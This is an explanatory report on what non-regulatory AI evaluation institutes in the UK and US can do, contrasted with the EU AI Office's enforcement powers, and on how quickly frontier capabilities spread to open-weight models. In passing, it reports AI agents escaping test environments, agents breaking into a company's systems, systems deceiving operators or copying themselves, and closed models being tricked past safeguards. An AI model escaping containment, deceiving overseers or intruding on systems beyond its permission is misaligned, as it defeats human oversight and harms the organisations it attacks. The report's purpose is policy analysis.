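# What government AI evaluation institutes can do without regulating: informing developers, deployers and the public as advanced AI spreads

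## Government evaluation institutes and the spread of AI capabilities

Government AI evaluation institutes are public bodies that test artificial intelligence systems and report what they find. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their staff test the most advanced models, in some cases before the public can use them, for skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Neither institute is a regulator, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model, forbid its release or impose a fine. They can test, advise, bring people together and publish, and any effect they have depends on what companies, other organisations, ministers and citizens do with the results.

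The two bodies have had five names between them in three years, and the US executive branch has stopped using the words "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Some terms therefore need defining before the history.

### The main terms

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, such as giving a chatbot last year's pharmacy licensing exam and marking its answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such tests into parts, including the task, the exact system tested, the conditions in which it works, the measure of success and a baseline for comparison. For the pharmacy exam, an evaluator would record which version of the chatbot sat it, whether the chatbot could search the web, how many attempts it had and how human candidates scored, because a hospital could learn very little from a pass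 without those details.

Carro and colleagues leave out studies of what happens once people use a system in real settings. It would take a trial, not just a good exam score, to show whether pharmacists make fewer mistakes when they use the chatbot. The score also doesn't determine whether anyone may sell the chatbot. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, likewise describes evaluation as a way to improve understanding of a system, not as a pass/fail test.

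A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI, which trains the models behind ChatGPT. A deployer uses a model in its own work or products, such as a hospital that uses one to draft discharge letters. Some companies are both. A developer may need an evaluation to show whether a model is safe to release, while a deployer mostly wants to know whether it can do a particular job.

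Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse a request or block a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot recall them.

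Diffusion means the spread of a capability from the laboratory that first has it to other developers, deployers and individuals. Suppose one company's model is the first that can find a serious flaw in the software of a home internet router. The capability diffuses as rival models gain the same ability, as customers get access to those models, and as someone releases an open-weight model that can also do it.

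Adoption across the economy, meaning how many organisations use AI in their work and how much, is separate from the spread of capabilities. If a thousand law firms start summarising contracts with a two-year-old model, adoption rises but no new capability has spread. The router-hacking model could reach every competent criminal within a week of its posting while hardly any business used it. Adoption statistics are therefore a poor guide to exposure, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model.

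### The United Kingdom institute

The British body grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. That November, as the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, the government made the team permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission followed from that sense of being caught unprepared, and was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

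Ministers gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information on a voluntary basis between companies, governments, academics, civil society and the public.

One argument for having a government evaluate AI models was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. The government also thought that only a government could run tests that bear on national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what companies could tell one another, and the government thought that an institute they trusted might act as a go-between.

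The early testing programme had four parts:

- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning skills with legitimate uses that could also help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon;
- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democratic institutions;
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build around their models;
- loss of control, for example a system that deceives its operators or copies itself to other machines.

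In the same document, the government said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's access to models depended on pledges from the leading companies. The government also conceded that evaluations might not reveal everything a model can do, even though the institute's mission is to prevent surprise.

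On 14 February 2025, UK technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government dropped one subject from the institute's work, saying in a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

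Critics thought the institute's allegiance had changed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The rest of the record is consistent with a smaller change. In a written statement to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute's current examples of its research include cyber misuse, safeguards, the autonomy of AI systems, their influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. Loss of control has remained part of the programme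 throughout, but bias and discrimination are no longer visible in it.

The institute's stated audience has also changed, though less noticeably. In 2023 it intended its findings for private companies and the public, among others. Its mission now is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It still works with companies on the safety of their models and gives away testing software such as Inspect, but it now does so more out of habit than because of a stated purpose.

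### The United States centre

The US AI Safety Institute began on 1 November 2023, the same week President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* that its measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would establish the institute. NIST maintains reference standards in fields ranging from time to chemistry and helps industry write technical standards, so the institute inherited a tradition of measuring things for companies without regulating them.

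*Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a broad set of first tasks for the institute: standards for safety and model testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, efforts to reduce algorithmic discrimination, privacy-preserving AI, and work with similar institutes abroad, such as the UK's. A year later, the Department of Commerce reported that the institute had signed agreements with leading companies on research and testing, and had completed its first test of a new advanced model before release. The department had also created a consortium of about 280 outside organisations to work on AI safety.

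In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new list of tasks omits discrimination, privacy and content authentication. It adds assessments of "adversary" AI systems, of how widely foreign systems are used and of hidden backdoors in them. CAISI was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control, which the British had kept.

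After the change of government, CAISI's core method was still to seek voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous capabilities. The consortium also continued, though FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it too dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. Its new working groups include one on risks and impacts and another on bias in generative tools, subjects that CAISI's mandate no longer mentions.

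### "Super intelligence" and the mandate of 2026

The latest renaming resulted from a change in vocabulary across the US executive branch. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. He had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

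Under the full text of Trump's order, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, "SI" covers exactly the technologies that an existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, including quite ordinary software. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly everything, but the federal term does not imply that level of ability. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until one takes effect, readers can take "SI" in a federal document to mean "AI". Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or historical documents, so both terms will appear in federal documents for years.

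By the day after the order, NIST's general page on AI was titled "Super intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that a State Department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would go to work for the White House.

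The centre's written mandate is now on a NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It lists the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, in the same order.

| Part of the mandate | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | CAISI, "AI systems" | CAISSI, "SI systems" |
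| Security guidelines and voluntary standards | Help for industry on standards, together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST units | The same help, together with "NIST staff" |
| Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for national security risks | "AI" | "SI", no other change |
| Assessment of US and adversary systems, foreign adoption and international competition | "AI" | "SI", no other change |
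| Assessment of security flaws and foreign influence in adversary systems | "AI" | "SI", no other change |
| Coordination with defence, energy, homeland security, White House science and intelligence bodies | Identical | Identical |
| Resistance to foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards | Work on AI standards with the Information Technology Laboratory | Work on SI standards with "NIST staff" |
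| Closing paragraph | The centre stays within NIST and coordinates with other NIST units and Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security | No such paragraph |

Apart from its vocabulary, the mandate differs in two ways. It no longer gives a named role to the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing arm, although "NIST staff" could include the people who work there. It also no longer says that the centre will remain within NIST. That omission may mean nothing, since the mandate appears on NIST's own website, but it is harder to dismiss because officials were moving towards the White House in the same weeks.

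Neither version contains an instruction to publish test results or mentions the public, which are striking omissions for a body that works through information. CAISI did publish assessments of models, including one of GLM-5.2, but it did so by choice and was free to stop. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing them.

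### Other countries, and the question they share

Several countries besides Britain and the United States have AI safety institutes, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a global network of them. The institutes' work ranges from testing models to writing guidance for local industry, and their legal basis also varies. In the European Union, evaluation is part of a regulatory system. Carro and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as the first case of a government mandating evaluations of general-purpose models. Without such a law, officials may have to ask the developer for access to a model before they can test it.

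The Associated Press compares the American centre with the agency responsible for road safety, whose researchers crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the damage, share the data with the public and then set standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI institutes can test a model if its developer gives them access or makes it publicly available, and they can publish what they find, but they can't set binding standards. Developers also run their own tests and hire outside firms to run more, which led Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, to ask the Associated Press what role government testing plays at all. His question applies in Britain as much as in the United States, and it becomes harder to answer as capabilities spread from a few companies that officials can contact to users whom nobody can list.

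## What makes a role non-regulatory

A consumer magazine can ruin a car's sales with a bad review, but nobody would call the magazine a regulator, because it can't give the carmaker an order. An evaluation institute may likewise have a lot of influence over companies without regulating them. Four questions show whether a public body has gone further than influence:

- Can it compel access to a model, or must it ask?
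- Can it block a release, or take a model off the market afterwards?
- Can it punish a company, for instance with a fine?
- Can it set terms that others must meet?

A body is non-regulatory if the answer to all four questions is no. Any yes makes it a regulator, though one that can only demand documents is much milder than one that can ban a product.

The US centre and the UK institute have none of these powers. A licensing authority, by contrast, can keep a product off the market by withholding approval. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the medicines regulator approves it. The regulator hardly needs a separate power to compel access, because an applicant that withholds its trial data gets no licence. It can also attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it later. Neither Britain nor the United States has such an authority for AI models.

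### The European Commission's powers

The European Union doesn't license models either, but its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the office is investigating a "systemic" risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. The Commission may request access, including to source code, and the request must state the fine for refusing. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further than most voluntary testers could hope for. The Commission can ask for the model's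 weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats this as a power to require those steps, backed by fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

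The Commission has less freedom to set terms, because the main duties come from the Act itself. But if a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

| Body | Compel access? | Block a release? | Punish? | Set binding terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No | No | No | No, its guidelines are voluntary |
| UK institute | No | No | No | No |
| Licensing authority | In effect, since an applicant needs to supply evidence | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, at least by withdrawing a licence | Yes, as licence conditions |
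| European Commission, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, though a model needs no prior approval | Yes, with fines | Partly, since the Act sets the main duties |

The Commission began with the mildest of these powers. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to the 24th, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to the 29th. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Two weeks later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

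### Voluntary guidance that becomes the expected standard

On 16 October 2026 the US centre published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The practices are voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law. The centre wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to deal with agents that break out of the limits their operators have set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists two of them: any network access an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway, and training should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risks.

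Suppose, though, that an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and wrecks a hospital's records. The hospital sues, and its lawyers ask why the developer had no monitored gateway when three federal bodies had recommended one. A court might accept the ten practices as a fair account of reasonable care. An insurer might then refuse to cover a developer that doesn't follow them, and a bank might write them into its contracts with AI suppliers. Developers would find the practices hard to ignore, and the centre would seem to have set terms that others must meet.

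The centre would still be non-regulatory, because the court, the insurer and the bank would each have made its own decision. The developer could argue in court that its controls were just as good, and it could look for another insurer. But the people who draft such guidance can't treat it as mere advice once they know who is reading it. A careless sentence could cost a company as much as a badly written regulation, and guidance goes through fewer of the procedures that usually precede a regulation. Members of NIST's consortium did comment on the October practices, which is some protection, though less than a legal right to be consulted.

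The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it is part of a regulatory system because the Commission both promotes the code and investigates companies that decline to sign it. Christoph, citing the Commission's guidelines, reports that these companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

### Test results that another ministry acts on

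An institute that cannot regulate can pass its results to a ministry that can. The US government has shown that it will restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer whose model is restricted may not care much whether the same office tested it and ordered the restriction.

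European law has a formal version of this arrangement. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The alert doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, but it can lead the AI Office to open an evaluation, which comes with access powers. The panel remains an adviser because the AI Office decides whether to act.

That separation would disappear if the second decision became automatic. If a law required an export permit for any model that scored above 80 on an institute's hacking test, the institute would decide which models needed permits every time it ran the test, and would change the law in practice every time it made the test harder or easier. It would be setting binding terms even if another ministry issued the permits. An institute that wants to stay non-regulatory therefore has reason to report what a model did and how uncertain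 the result is, and to let somebody else set the threshold for action.

### A voluntary framework that firms may fear to refuse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a formally voluntary testing scheme. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped that draft in May.

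The text that Trump signed, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework with three parts:

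- a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies;
- it can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners";
- it can help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work. NIST had a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention the US centre. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

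The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still confidential when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and there is no known report of its release since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

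By the four questions this is a non-regulatory scheme, since a developer may stay out and the order provides no penalty if it does. Lawyers have still had some trouble describing it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and stressed how much machinery it creates. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) used the term "voluntary regulatory regime", which seems contradictory.

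A developer has several reasons to hesitate before refusing to take part. The federal government is a potential customer, and three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Companies that take part help decide who receives a powerful model first. By July the government had also acted against an Anthropic model, so developers knew it had other ways to restrict their models.

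None of this proves that any company took part out of fear. Altman's praise is weak evidence either way, because a company that felt threatened would also have reason to be polite. Better evidence would be what happened to a company that refused. While participation stays secret, outsiders can't look for such a case and have to trust that companies take part voluntarily.

### A body that licenses private auditors

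Developers can limit the access of the outside firms that test their models, or do without them, as AP has pointed out. One possible remedy is to make these auditors answer to the government as well as to the developers that hire them. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a US House bill, proposes such a scheme.

Under the draft, an auditor would be a licensed "independent verification organization". It would check whether a developer complies with the bill's transparency and audit rules and takes adequate precautions against catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause this harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make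 a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The scheme covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year and have begun to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to judge how much danger is acceptable in return for benefits such as faster drug research, which is a much larger question than whether a company has followed its own procedures.

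A body that licenses auditors of AI developers would be a regulator even if it never examined a model or contacted a developer, because auditors would have to meet its terms to get a licence. It could also indirectly affect developers a great deal by deciding who is fit to audit them.

The draft would also have the US centre run its own evaluations, write voluntary guidelines and analyse the auditors' reports. Analysing those reports wouldn't make the centre a regulator, because they would result from the bill without any order from the centre. Granting the licences as well would make it a regulator, and developers might then become more careful about what they showed its staff during voluntary tests.

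### Candour and accountability

Dean Ball, a policy writer who is wary of AI regulation, sees the US AI Safety Institute's lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, because it meant that "most (though not all)" of his "political economy concerns" did not apply. He explained his view in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025, when a memo from the new administration had put almost all of the institute's staff at risk of dismissal. Ball wanted the government to keep "a robust capacity" to evaluate the catastrophic harm that advanced systems could do "in the hands of determined malicious actors". He thought this was obviously a job for government and that the institute should get more funding.

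Ball saw "a critical nonregulatory role in the diffusion of advanced AI" for the institute in the longer term. By diffusion he mostly meant adoption by businesses. His example is a hospital's chief technology officer who wants an AI system to update health records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the officer to do a good job, and neither the officer nor the regulator knows what that would involve. Ball proposes better measurement. He accepts that the institute couldn't write tests for every use of AI, but it could release testing tools, publish guidelines for people who write tests and perhaps pay for some tests in particular industries. Businesses could then adopt AI with more confidence, and regulators could write more specific rules.

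The last step matters for defining a non-regulatory role because Ball expects other bodies to build regulation on the institute's work. A commenter on the essay preferred a narrower institute, with existing regulators commissioning most of the tests for their own industries.

Others argue for a body without powers on grounds of trust. A developer with a worrying test result has more reason to show it to officials who can only help than to officials who could use it to justify a fine. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Ted Budd credited the US centre's partnerships with leading laboratories for making its experts a "trusted resource" for them.

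The EU's first months of enforcement give this argument some support. AI companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but on 6 November the Commission had to send OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, a friendlier relationship with officials wouldn't help companies report what they don't know, and Virkkunen also said that they sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing.

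Voluntary access is also most likely to miss the developers with the most to hide, since they have the most reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June scheme could have gaps if major developers don't take part. The problem grows as more companies become able to build powerful models, because good relations with three or four laboratories don't give an institute access to the rest.

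Critics of informal arrangements worry instead that a government can press a company without using a formal power, leaving the company nowhere to appeal. The EU's formal process gives companies several protections. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline. The company can object to an outside expert who isn't independent. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, with some redactions. But in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before it has opened formal proceedings.

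The June order offers companies no comparable procedure, and like most executive orders it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. The public has less information than the companies, which know what the government has asked of them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions.

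Some of the secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules of the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, and that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the NSA's standards. The government could make both changes without compelling developers to do anything.

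## The argument for public information while capabilities spread

An institute that can't stop the release of a model can still find out what the model does, and tell people while few others have anything as capable. The case for giving a public body this job has five premises:

1. Leading models acquire a new capability first.
2. Other developers and users get it after a lag.
3. Defenders and ordinary users can prepare during the lag if somebody warns them.
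4. Private parties produce too little of the information behind such a warning, or share too little of it.
5. A government body can supply the information better than they can.

The argument needs all five. If there were no lag, for example, hospitals would get a warning about a new hacking skill at the same time as criminals got the skill. And if developers already published everything a hospital needs to know, a government institute would only repeat it.

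### Why the leading models come first

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, but the price of any given result falls quickly. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could correctly classify 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what follows from this. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. Hardware turns the money into a number of computing operations, *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

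*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance every year. Developers can reach last year's performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and they can reach higher performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose an AI model can find serious flaws in router software once its performance passes 100 on some scale. The company with the largest budget passes 100 first. A mid-sized firm gets there two years later and a hobbyist some years after that, but by then the large company might be at 300. The access effect has spread the skill, while the performance effect has kept the large company ahead, so it will probably also be first to reach the next dangerous skill. The basic model assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from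 better chips and algorithms. But the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead.

But some dangerous capabilities may not need a large model. Training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year. A university laboratory could train a similar tool to predict how viruses infect human cells, which might help someone design a weapon, and the laboratory would not be on any list of leading developers. Pilz and colleagues accept this, but expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

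That is a judgement, and the evidence for it is better in some fields than in others. The UK institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, reports that the most capable have consistently been closed models. An institute that watches only the largest developers is therefore better placed to warn about hacking than about biology.

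The first developer whose model has a particular capability may also fail to notice it. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous tests, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release, when malicious users can find them too.

### How long the lag lasts

Most estimates of an open-weight model's lag look backwards from its release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the independent analyst yaroslavvb (2026), defines the lag as the time between the date any proprietary model first scored at least as well and the open model's release. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had already reached its score on an index of general ability.

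Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many measures of capability into a single index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, a gap of 8 points on this index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

The scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. The top of that range is higher than its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The average lag across several models is a better guide than the lag of any one model.

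AISI tested only the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, using 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones that would suit a data analyst with little security training to ones that would suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

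AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag combines GLM-5.2's results on the short tasks and in the networks. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The results also can't show whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. AISI did little to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

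The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, so it seemed to be shrinking. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months on a separate index of cyber skills, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The two organisations use different tests and their ranges overlap, so it isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The lag also varies by skill. Open-weight models were about 7 months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

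A sceptic can fairly object that past lags don't predict the next one. AISI says this itself about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so its figures can't show how soon an open-weight model will match them. In July, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model was still well below the latest closed models, which at least suggests that the jump didn't spread immediately. An institute can address some of this uncertainty by publishing a range for the lag and measuring again whenever a strong open model appears.

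Some attackers won't need to wait for an open-weight model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists several quicker routes, including tricking a closed model into ignoring its safeguards and stealing its weights. For people who succeed, the lag is close to zero. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

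But the developer of a closed model can at least block customers who misuse it, which isn't possible with downloaded weights. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable V4-Pro. The lag before open-weight release matters even if a few attackers gain the skill sooner, because it is roughly how long the skill takes to become available to anyone, without supervision and often at a lower price.

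### What people can do with a warning

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. One is to control which capabilities developers create and who gets them. The other, which they call adaptation, is to change the rest of society so that the same capability does less damage. Control gets harder as training gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Supervising ever smaller developers would be difficult and intrusive.

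In their example of adaptation, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find, and defend against others by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage of a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers. A company is more likely to pay for these measures if somebody credible has told it that such attacks are about to become cheap.

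In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI and when those users can do it. For cybersecurity, she suggests using this time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in treatments that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

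Toner thinks limited delays in releasing open models are worthwhile because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, by starting it earlier. If trials show that a model is close to helping a novice produce a known pathogen, hospitals and vaccine makers can start preparing before any model can do so. An institute can help make such forecasts even when it has no say over releases.

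She rejects the alternative of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Reaching a given level of skill keeps getting cheaper, so officials would have to watch more and more people, as if the uranium needed for a bomb shrank until any large garden contained enough. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also points to the difficulty of such control. It accepts that people may misuse AI, but notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the material to be guarded was scarce.

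The obvious weakness of a buffer is that attackers tend to move faster than defenders. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, so its success doesn't prove that a hospital with two IT staff could do the same.

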